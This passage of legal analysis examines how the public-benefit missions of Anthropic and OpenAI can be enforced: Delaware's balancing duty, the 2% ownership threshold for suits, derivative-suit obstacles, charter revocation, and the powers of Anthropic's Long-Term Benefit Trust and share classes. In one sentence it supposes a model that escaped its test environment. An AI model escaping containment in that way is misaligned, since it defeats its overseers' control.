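The balancing duty is mostly a duty to go through a process, so the outcome in the translators example would probably depend on what the board's minutes show. If the directors read the safety team's report, discussed the effect on jobs and then voted for release, a court would almost certainly uphold the decision, even if it thought they had given profit too much weight. A plaintiff would have a much better case if the report never reached the board, or if the directors discussed only revenue.

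Owning stock in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which makes a conflict harder to prove. A director with $5 billion of Anthropic stock could vote to release a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

Directors are also unlikely to personally pay damages for balancing competing interests badly. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Without such a provision, a plaintiff can realistically hope only for an injunction or a declaration that the board broke the law.

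### The report to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company met the objectives.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. It could make publishing safety research an objective, measure progress by the number of papers, and report success in a year when the company released a dangerous model. The law does not require an outside audit or a public report, although a company can commit to either in its certificate or bylaws. OpenAI's MOU with California does require a public report every year.

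A report could still help a plaintiff. If a board said it would judge itself by the share of models that passed outside safety tests, and then stopped paying for the tests, a court could see that the board had dropped its own standard. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to suits over balancing, so a stockholder with one share could probably sue a PBC that sent no report.

### The ownership threshold

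According to a casebook on H2O, stockholders in an ordinary Delaware corporation can bring a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf) no matter how few shares they own. To sue over a PBC's balancing duty, however, the plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of its outstanding shares on the day they file. If the PBC is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

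Section 367 used to be headed "Derivative suits" (Justia, *2017 Delaware Code*, 2017). It now covers "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty, so a small stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

The $2 million alternative lowers the threshold at any listed company worth more than $100 million, because 2% of such a company is worth more than $2 million. In May 2026 Anthropic was private, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) put its value at $965 billion, so a plaintiff needed about $19.3 billion of stock. At the November offering price of $83 a share, confirmed by Anthropic (2026), a plaintiff needed 24,097 shares, worth about $2 million.

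| Company | Status | Approximate value | Value of 2% | Stock a plaintiff needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Private | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Listed | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group PBC, June 2026 | Private | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |

The $1.5 trillion figure comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The dollar values of 2% are rough because section 367 measures the 2% by number of shares, and some classes of stock are worth more than others.

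A hundred people with 241 Anthropic shares each could have met the threshold together at the offering price. The number of shares required changes with the stock price. On the morning of December 4 the stock traded at $114.44, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), so 17,477 shares were enough. If a safety scandal cut the stock to half its offering price, plaintiffs would need 48,193 shares, and a group that had qualified before the scandal might no longer qualify when it had most reason to sue. A fall in the price after they filed would not disqualify them.

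Many early Anthropic employees probably own more than $2 million of stock, so a single former safety researcher might qualify to sue. Large pension funds would qualify too. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board almost certainly would not, because its one share has no economic value.

Some of Anthropic's competitors may also meet the threshold. When Anthropic listed, it sold about $26 billion of nonvoting shares to seven companies, including Google and Microsoft. The threshold in Section 367 depends on shares, not votes, so Google, which makes the rival Gemini models, could hold enough stock to sue over Anthropic's mission. Being a competitor would not by itself let Google sue a charity over its mission. However, a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf has to represent the other stockholders fairly, and a judge might well decide that a competitor could not.

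### Why listing does not make a case easier to win

Anthropic's listing cut by a factor of almost 10,000 the value of the shares that stockholders must own to sue. The directors have the same protection as before, and stockholders must still meet the other requirements for a derivative suit.

Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation law, a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision they challenge. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on November 19, 2026 cannot bring a derivative suit over a model the company released that summer. A campaign group that wants to be able to sue over a future scandal would have to buy its $2 million of stock beforehand and hold it. If several people pool their shares, each would probably have to meet this requirement.

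The other main obstacle is the board. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the plaintiff must normally ask the directors to bring it, or show that at least half of them could not consider the request impartially. In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors do not lose their impartiality merely because a plaintiff accuses them of carelessness for which they would not have to pay damages. Most balancing claims would be of this kind, because section 365 makes directors without a conflict very unlikely to pay damages. A court would therefore usually let the directors whose balancing is being challenged decide whether the company should sue.

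A stockholder could try to avoid this by suing directly, which does not require a request to the board. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the same court held that whether a claim is direct depends on who suffered the harm and who would benefit from the remedy. The stockholder could argue that they bought shares in a company that promised to balance, and that an order to balance would restore what they bought. The company would reply that any harm fell on the company or the public. Section 367 mentions individual suits, which helps the stockholder a little, but does not specify when they are allowed.

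Funding these suits is also a problem. Lawyers who bring derivative suits usually work for a share of what they recover, and an injunction against releasing a model yields no money to share. A court can award fees when a suit produces a valuable change in how a company is run, but lawyers would be taking a large risk by bringing a new kind of claim.

### OpenAI's stockholders

OpenAI has not listed its shares, although O'Brien reported that it filed confidential paperwork for a stock offering in June 2026. Until it lists, anyone suing over the balancing duty must own 2% of OpenAI Group PBC, or about $17 billion of stock at its June valuation. If it listed at that valuation, $2 million of stock would be enough.

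The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each hold about a quarter of the PBC, so either could sue alone. A few other large investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, probably could too. Employees would struggle to reach the $17 billion in shares needed to sue, even by pooling their holdings.

The Foundation has the best reason to sue, because it has the same mission as the PBC and no owners who want a profit. But nearly all of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to vote to sue themselves. The Foundation also needs a lawsuit less than other stockholders do, since it can remove the PBC's directors, and if its board is unwilling to remove them, it is unlikely to sue them.

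An attorney general could try to break this deadlock. Neither California nor Delaware owns stock in the PBC, so neither state could bring a section 367 claim itself. But the Foundation is a charity, so an attorney general could argue that its directors had breached their duties by refusing to sue. A court could then remove those directors or let someone else sue on the Foundation's behalf. As directors, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano might make the same argument, but either route would be a slow way to stop the release of a model.

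Microsoft's interests are mostly financial, so it would be more likely to complain that OpenAI had given profit too little weight, for example by pausing the training of a new model. OpenAI could answer that its certificate lets directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

The mission-only rule might also help smaller stockholders sue. If the PBC's directors released an unsafe model to meet a revenue target, a stockholder could argue that they had broken this rule rather than the balancing duty, so the 2% threshold did not apply. OpenAI would say that the rule is a special form of balancing. A court could reasonably agree with either side.

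### The lack of precedents

Delaware created the balancing duty in 2013, but no well-known decision has held that a PBC's directors breached it, perhaps partly because few large PBCs have had ordinary public stockholders. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) lists the public PBCs Warby Parker (eyewear), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software), all much smaller than Anthropic. In a private PBC, the stockholders who meet the 2% threshold are usually founders and big investors, who can call a director instead of suing.

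A case about an ordinary corporation suggests what the PBC form adds. James McRitchie, an investor in Meta, argued that its directors should consider the harm that Facebook and Instagram did to the wider economy, because most of Meta's stockholders also own shares in many other companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. If Meta were a PBC, McRitchie could have based his argument on section 365, which requires directors to consider people outside the company. He would still have had to overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

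### Claims that avoid the threshold

A stockholder with only a few shares can still bring the claims available in any Delaware corporation, including a claim that the board failed to oversee a serious risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case continue because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the company's business.

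The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose board had no system for hearing about dangerous models. The claim would not depend on the company's mission. It also has an advantage over a balancing claim, because a complete failure to monitor counts as bad faith and the directors might therefore have to pay damages. But *Marchand* only helps against a board that made almost no effort, so OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be a good defense even if its work was poor.

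Stockholders can also inspect certain company records, including board minutes, under section 220 of the corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but they don't have to hold a minimum stake. This could be the most practical first step for an Anthropic stockholder, because a balancing claim depends heavily on what the directors read and discussed. Amendments in 2025 limited the right mostly to formal documents, so a stockholder might obtain the minutes of a meeting about a model but not the engineers' messages about the model.

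Listing also exposes a company to suits under federal securities law. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it tested every model before release, stockholders who lost money could sue. Their claim would be that they were misled, so the court would not have to consider whether the model was good for humanity.

### Giving up PBC status

A company can end the balancing duty by ceasing to be a PBC. This generally required a two-thirds vote until Delaware dropped that requirement in 2020. Section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits, so a PBC can amend its certificate like any other corporation. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger vote.

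Allbirds was a shoe company and a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Current Report on Form 8-K/A* (2026). In April 2026 it announced that it would become an AI computing business called NewBird AI, and it asked stockholders to remove its commitment to environmental conservation, Fortune (2026) reported. Stockholders approved that proposal and the three others at the annual meeting, including the sale of the shoe business, according to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*.

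Musk's company xAI is a better-known example, but it left under Nevada law. It formed as a benefit corporation there in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Justia's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019) shows that leaving requires a "minimum status vote", which the Nevada Legislature (2026) defines as approval by at least two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally cannot vote. This higher requirement evidently did not stop xAI, a private company whose founder and investors could agree among themselves.

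Nevada's rule would matter much more at Anthropic, because the trust's single share is a class of its own. If Anthropic were a Nevada benefit corporation, the trust could block an exit. Under Delaware's default rule, the founders could approve an exit with their 50.1% of general votes, but the board would have to propose it first, and the trust has the right to elect most of the directors. At OpenAI, the PBC cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written approval.

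A company can also weaken its stated benefit while remaining a PBC. If Anthropic changed its benefit to "advancing technology", its directors would still owe the balancing duty, but almost anything the company did would promote the benefit. The duty would also apply when the directors proposed the change, so a stockholder could challenge the proposal. The board would probably win if it had discussed the reasons for the change and taken advice.

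### Revoking a charter

Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. The attorney general does not need to own stock to do this. The section applies to PBCs because they follow ordinary corporate law except where their own rules differ.

Jennings could argue that a PBC misuses its powers if it attracts customers and staff by promising to benefit humanity and then ignores that promise. The company would reply that her suit seeks to enforce the balancing duty, which only stockholders above the threshold may do. She could answer that revocation punishes the abuse of a privilege Delaware granted, rather than enforcing that duty. Section 367 is worded broadly enough to make this a real dispute.

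Even if she won that point, she would face a demanding standard. In *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), the Court of Chancery looked for a sustained course of fraud, immorality or breaches of statute. One reckless release would probably not qualify, though years of lying to regulators about safety tests might.

Revocation would also be a poor way to protect the public from an AI company. The court could appoint a receiver to wind up the business, who would have to pay its creditors and sell its assets, including the models. The highest bidder might be less careful with the models than the original company. Revoking the charter of OpenAI's PBC would probably also destroy much of the value of the Foundation's stake, which is meant for charity. Jennings could get more by threatening to seek revocation and agreeing not to sue in return for a safety commitment.

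### Does the form bind directors or protect them?

Supporters of PBCs can point out that balancing is compulsory. An ordinary company that promises to benefit humanity can drop the promise when it becomes expensive. A PBC's directors have to keep considering the stated benefit, report on it, and answer to stockholders in court. Most directors try to obey the law even if a lawsuit is unlikely, and their lawyers will tell them to record how they weighed each interest. A safety team also has more influence if the board must read its report than if the report goes no further than a product manager.

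But the form was also designed to free directors from pressure to maximize profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-ads website Craigslist had adopted a takeover defense to preserve its culture of public service. The Court of Chancery struck it down because directors of a for-profit corporation could not use such a defense to protect a mission at stockholders' expense. Had Craigslist been a PBC, its founders would have had a much better argument for the defense.

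Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press a similar example. In 2022, Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they believed he would run it badly. A PBC's board could have weighed the price against the sale's effect on public debate.

The protective view fits the statute better. Directors can cite the public benefit as a defense against stockholders who want more profit. Stockholders who want more public benefit have to meet the threshold, overcome the board's control of derivative suits, and show that the directors failed a standard that almost any considered decision will satisfy. The form is still useful to directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit. If Anthropic's directors wanted to delay a model for a year at a cost of $10 billion, the statute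 would make it very hard for an investor who objected to the loss to stop them. But it would be about as hard for an investor worried about safety to stop them from releasing the model early, as long as the directors had read the safety report before deciding.

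## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An investor who thinks Anthropic's directors are neglecting safety would struggle to win in court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can more simply replace the directors it elected. But the trustees could also neglect the mission, and even fewer people can sue them than can sue the directors.

### Who can enforce the trust

English courts generally refused to uphold a trust that had neither a charitable purpose nor beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce it. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), Ann Cracherode had left her estate for the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality". The court held that benevolence was broader than charity, so it could not supervise the gift as a charitable one. No particular person had a right to the money either, so the gift failed and Cracherode's relatives received the estate.

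Section 3556 in Title 12 of the Delaware Code allows noncharitable purpose trusts and lets the trust document name an enforcer. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the LTBT, the trust agreement names Anthropic itself and any group of stockholders that has owned a large enough combined stake for long enough. They do not specify the size of the stake or the length of time.

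The public is not on this list. Suppose the trustees re-elected the same directors every year without asking any questions, while Anthropic released models that had failed its own safety tests. Neither Claude's users nor a safety charity could sue the trustees. An Anthropic researcher with a few thousand shares would need much larger stockholders to join the case.

Even a very large investor might have to wait to enforce the trust. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20, 2026. That is about 500 times what a plaintiff needs to sue over the balancing duty. But a company that bought its first shares that day would not yet have held them long enough to enforce the trust, unless the required period is extremely short.

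The named enforcers also have mixed reasons to sue. Anthropic's board would decide whether the company brings a case, so directors whom the trust elected would be voting on whether to sue the trustees, who can remove them. Long-standing investors are freer to act, but most of them invested to make money. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission, so an investor could accuse them of giving profit too little weight. Trustees who slow Anthropic down may therefore be more likely to be sued under the enforcement clause than trustees who do nothing.

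Either kind of suit would be hard to win. Enforcers can hold trustees to the terms of the trust but cannot give them orders. Courts rarely overrule a choice that a trust leaves to its trustees, unless the trustees acted dishonestly or never considered the matter. If the trustees read a worrying safety report and then re-elected every director, a court would almost certainly uphold the decision. An enforcer would have a better case if the trustees had never asked for the report.

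A dissenting trustee might be a more likely plaintiff than any investor. Trust law generally lets one trustee sue the others for a breach, for much the same reasons Justice Traynor gave in *Holt* for letting a minority of a charity's trustees sue. But LTBT trustees serve one-year terms and vote on who serves next, so the majority could wait for the dissenter's term to run out.

### Could an attorney general enforce it?

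Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, enforces charitable trusts and could step in if a court decided that the LTBT was charitable. Judges consider a trust's purpose as well as its label. Jennings could point out that the trustees work for the long-term benefit of humanity and have no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the trust's share will never earn a profit.

The main obstacle is that a charitable trust can have only charitable purposes. The LTBT's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, which includes the financial interests of stockholders. Looking after investors' returns is even further from charity than the bishop's "liberality". Morley and colleagues also relied on section 3556, which suggests they did not mean to create a charity. A court would probably rule against Jennings.

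If she won, she could ask the court to replace trustees who had ignored their duties, as the Court of Chancery did when it appointed new trustees for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. She would gain no direct power over Anthropic's money or its models, because the trust owns neither. A judge would be very reluctant to tell the trustees which directors to elect.

Anthropic has put far more valuable property into a separate Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the fund could give money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. If a charity owned the shares, an attorney general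 could stop it from wasting them. But the shares carry no ordinary votes, so protecting them would not give the attorney general any say over how Anthropic develops AI. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds both a valuable stake and the power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's PBC.

### Share classes and votes after the listing

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The terms below come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its listing, and from Lichtenberg's reading of it.

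| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
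| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders keep their 50.1% no matter how many shares Anthropic sells to the public or how many of their own they give away. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Even then, the public would not decide the outcome alone, because the founders also own Class A stock. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also votes shares belonging to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

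The trust cannot choose a majority of the board on its own. It elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, the Associated Press reported shortly before the listing. The AP expected the founders to control the committee.

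If the committee rejects the trust's choice, Anthropic's employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). They also decide if the trust tries to remove the seventh director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Employees vote through their Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. It is hard to guess which side they would take. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, but their managers answer to the founders, and many own stock that would fall in value if a model came out late.

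The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board makes the board's nominating committee less independent. Because of that power, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from needing an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

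In October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board, because it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. If its three directors had wanted to delay a dangerous model and the other three had wanted to release it, the vote would have tied. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, according to loops. If Anthropic kept that rule after the listing, Dario Amodei could have approved the release himself. An empty trust seat therefore helps the founders, as does any long dispute over who should fill it.

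Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, only the class of stock that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The founders therefore can't vote out the trust's three directors over a disagreement about safety, and the trust can't vote out the three directors elected by the other stockholders merely because it disagrees with them. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that if the trustees disagree with Anthropic's decisions, they must go to the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

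The founders' power could eventually end, because the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so ordinary stockholders would need several annual elections to replace all the directors they choose. Class T stock does not expire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

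### Who can change or end the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust with the agreement of Anthropic's stockholders. They could instead get the agreement of the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority was set to grow as the trust gained power.

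Anthropic's certificate used to specify the votes needed to change the trust's rights. From late 2025, it required either 85% of the voting power or a combination of votes that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of claims about the certificate. An earlier version also required the approval of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five with three trust directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

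By October 2026 the certificate no longer contained an override. Loops found only a clause for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, and conversion required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any power to end the trust against the trustees' wishes must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was not yet public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors still had such a power. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter defend that power.

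Delaware law gives the trust some protection whatever the certificate contains. Under section 242(b)(2) of the corporation law, the holders of a class of stock vote separately on any amendment that would harm the class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it can veto an amendment that would take away its power to elect directors.

A merger might get around that veto. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery held that a right to vote on harmful amendments did not cover a merger with a similar effect. Anthropic could in theory merge into a new company that had no Class T stock. The board would have to approve the merger first, so the founders would need the seventh director's support, or a vacant seat and a tie-breaking vote. Anthropic would also have to notify the trust in advance of some major transactions, which could give the trustees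 time to remove directors who supported the deal.

The trust agreement is the other weak point, because the veto over amendments to the certificate does not protect the trust's internal rules. If the agreement lets other people replace the trustees or dissolve the trust, they can gain control of the Class T share without changing the share's rights. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. They can clearly overrule it on the seventh director, if the founders control the nominating committee and the employees side with the committee. A power to end the trust would go much further, because the trust would also lose the three directors it elects alone.

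The listing has probably made a revolt by outside investors less likely. If the trust agreement still had an 85% override and counted the Class F share, outside investors could not reach 85% without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. The founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes. In 2023, skeptics of the trust worried mainly that investors would overrule it. The founders are now the bigger threat, because no override based on a general vote could succeed without them.

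According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public-benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone who did not support the company's mission. But the new holder could replace some directors with people who gave the public benefit little weight.

### The power to elect and the power to sue

In 2023, Anthropic justified the trust by pointing out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that these rights push directors toward profit. PBC status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, one with no financial stake. The trust received strong rights to elect and remove directors but a much weaker right to sue them.

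The trust cannot meet the 2% ownership threshold for a suit over the balancing duty. It owns one share, and if 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, 2% is roughly 340 million. It could not meet the $2 million alternative either, because its share has no economic rights and the trust cannot sell it, so a court would have no basis for valuing it at anything close to that sum. The 1,000 Class T shares the trust held until a reverse split in September 2026 would not have been enough either.

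The trustees could not easily buy the shares they would need to sue, since Anthropic designed the trust to keep them financially disinterested. They could instead sue together with a pension fund, which would supply the $2 million of stock while the trust supplied its knowledge of the company. The Public Benefit Fund has more than enough shares to sue, but if Anthropic controls the fund, Anthropic is unlikely to let it sue the company's directors.

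Other suits do not require a minimum stake.

| Type of case | Could the trust bring it? | What it could win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the balancing duty | Not alone | An injunction or a declaration |
| Failure to oversee a serious risk | Possibly | Damages for Anthropic |
| Inspection of records (section 220) | Yes, for a proper purpose | Board minutes and similar documents |
| Disputed election or removal (section 225) | Yes | A ruling on who is a director |
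| Breach of the trust's agreements with Anthropic | Yes | An order to provide information or give notice |

A claim that the board failed to oversee a serious risk, as in the Blue Bell ice cream case, belongs to the company. The trust would have one advantage over people who bought shares at the listing, because it has held Class T stock since 2023 and so owned stock when Anthropic made most of its important decisions. But the plaintiff must fairly represent the other stockholders, and Anthropic's directors would argue that a trust with no financial stake cannot do that. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

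Section 220 is more straightforward. The trust's main interest as a stockholder is in choosing directors, so finding out whether a director ignored a safety warning should be a proper purpose for inspecting records. A court might order Anthropic to produce the minutes of the meeting where the board discussed the warning. The directors the trust elected can also inspect company records as part of their job, without the trust having to sue.

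The trust's contract with Anthropic probably gives it better access to information than section 220 does. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. If the trustees asked for an engineer's report on a model that had escaped its test environment, Anthropic would struggle to call the request unreasonable. If Anthropic refused anyway, the trust could sue for breach of contract without proving that the directors had balanced competing interests badly.

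The trust also has a right to advance notice of some important actions. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The lawyers who drafted the terms describe only a right to notice, although a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions. To stop a transfer, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them in time. If Anthropic failed to give notice, the trust could ask a court to halt the transfer until it did.

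Section 225 is the most important of these rights because it protects the trust's power over the board. It lets any stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election or removal was valid. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trust had elected, the trust could get a ruling fairly quickly because the court usually expedites these cases.

The hardest case would involve the seventh director. If this director hid a failed safety test from the rest of the board and the trust removed them for misconduct, the committee might reply that the two sides merely disagreed about how serious the test was, so the trust needed the committee's consent. A judge would then have to decide whether the trust had cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors' failure to cooperate with the company's president was not cause for removal,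 but that a deliberate campaign of harassment could be. Hiding a failed safety test from fellow directors would be a much stronger reason for removal than voting to release the model.

Ordinary investors can use sections 220 and 225 too, even with a single Class A share. A small stockholder could ask a court to rule that a committee had wrongly blocked the trust's nominee, but could not make the trust nominate anyone. Nobody outside the trust can elect a director for it.

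### Arguments about whether the trust works

Anthropic has always presented the trust as an experiment. In 2023 it said it was not ready to offer the trust as an example for other companies, and Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment". Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme events, such as a race to release a model before anyone had tested it for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 rules out trustee authority over daily management or strategy.

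This limited role makes sense for five part-time outsiders, who could not sensibly review every change to Claude, but it makes the choice of trustees and directors very important. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from that group. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People who have run large institutions may be better at standing up to a chief executive, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

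Critics suspected early on that the trust was powerless. They argued that stockholders could apparently overrule it, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. It also objects that at least one director appointed by the trust had no visible focus on existential risk.

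The trust still has some power after the listing. It chooses three directors without anyone's consent, and they can read the company's records, question its executives and vote against a release. The founders cannot remove them over a disagreement. But the trust has no reliable way to win when the founders are determined to oppose it. It needs the seventh director for that, and it can get the person it wants only with the committee's agreement or the employees' support. In the months after Kreps resigned, the trust did not fill all the seats it had, which left it without a majority as the company prepared for a record stock offering. A search for a director can take a long time, so the delay does not prove that the trustees were afraid of a fight.

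Some early criticism of the trust concerned secrecy, which Anthropic has partly addressed. In October 2026, Loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on October 22. Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1, and Rijo's list of the exhibits includes "the trust and founder agreements", numbered 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic had announced the trust more than three years earlier, and investors had put billions of dollars into the company before the public could see the terms.

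The trustees also have a regular chance to speak in public. Anthropic (2026) ends its first annual *Public Benefit Report* with commentary from the trust, after the company's assessment of its own progress on matters such as AI safety and sharing AI's benefits. If the trustees said in a future report that Anthropic had ignored their warnings, they could damage its reputation, and perhaps its stock price, within hours and without a judge's permission. A large investor who read the report might also bring the balancing claim that the trust cannot bring alone.

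## Whether more people should be able to sue

Most people whom AI could help or harm have no way to enforce OpenAI's or Anthropic's mission in court. The case for changing that depends on four claims:

1. The missions matter to people who cannot sue over them.
2. Public officials do too little to enforce them.
3. Private plaintiffs would do better.
4. The gains from more lawsuits would exceed the costs.

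Someone who accepts three of these can still reject the conclusion. For example, if attorneys general already enforced these missions well enough, letting more people sue would mostly add legal bills.

### The people a mission affects

Donors who dislike how a charity spends its money can stop donating, and unhappy customers can usually switch to another company. Neither option helps someone in Lima who has never used ChatGPT but could lose their job, or in the worst case their life, because of how OpenAI develops AI. That person has a large stake in whether OpenAI keeps its promise but no influence over it.

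The best reply is that having a stake in a decision does not entitle someone to sue over it. Governments exist to handle dangers that everyone shares, and a safety law would also cover companies without a mission clause, such as Google and Meta.

This reply is a stronger objection to lawsuits over danger than to lawsuits over promises. OpenAI used its charitable purpose to attract donations and staff, and a safety law would not hold it to what it told them. But one capable enforcer is enough for a promise to humanity, so such a promise doesn't mean that everyone should have the right to sue.

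### Do attorneys general do too little?

State charity offices have few staff. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organization, counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff nationwide, or roughly one for every 3,000 public charities. Nearly a third of the offices that responded had less than one full-time position. The figures are ten years old, and California's office is larger than most. Still, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the attorneys general may lack "the will, the means or the political clout" to protect the public at OpenAI.

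So far, OpenAI is a poor example of neglect by attorneys general. Two of them reviewed its restructuring for more than a year, and one has since sued the company. A shortage of staff probably matters more from now on, because Bonta's office will have to notice problems that don't make headlines as the restructuring did, such as a safety committee that quietly stops asking questions.

An attorney general may also act for the wrong reasons. In July 2002, news broke that the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania, planned to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The state attorney general's office had earlier encouraged the trustees to diversify, because more than half of the trust's money was in one company. But people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and the attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running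 for governor. He asked a court to stop the sale and won an injunction in September. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, turning down $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

Not For Private Gain cites the ruling to support its view of control, but the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2008. They studied Hershey's share price and estimated that stopping the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. Nobody can prove what Fisher's motives were, and a judge agreed with him. But he protected voters' jobs, and the trust existed to help children. California's agreement with OpenAI contains a milder example. It requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, which benefits Californians more than humanity.

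Wider standing would not have solved the problem at Hershey, though. If Fisher erred, it was by intervening too much, and letting other people sue would not have stopped him. Wider standing helps only when officials are too busy or too timid to act.

### Rivals and founders with their own aims

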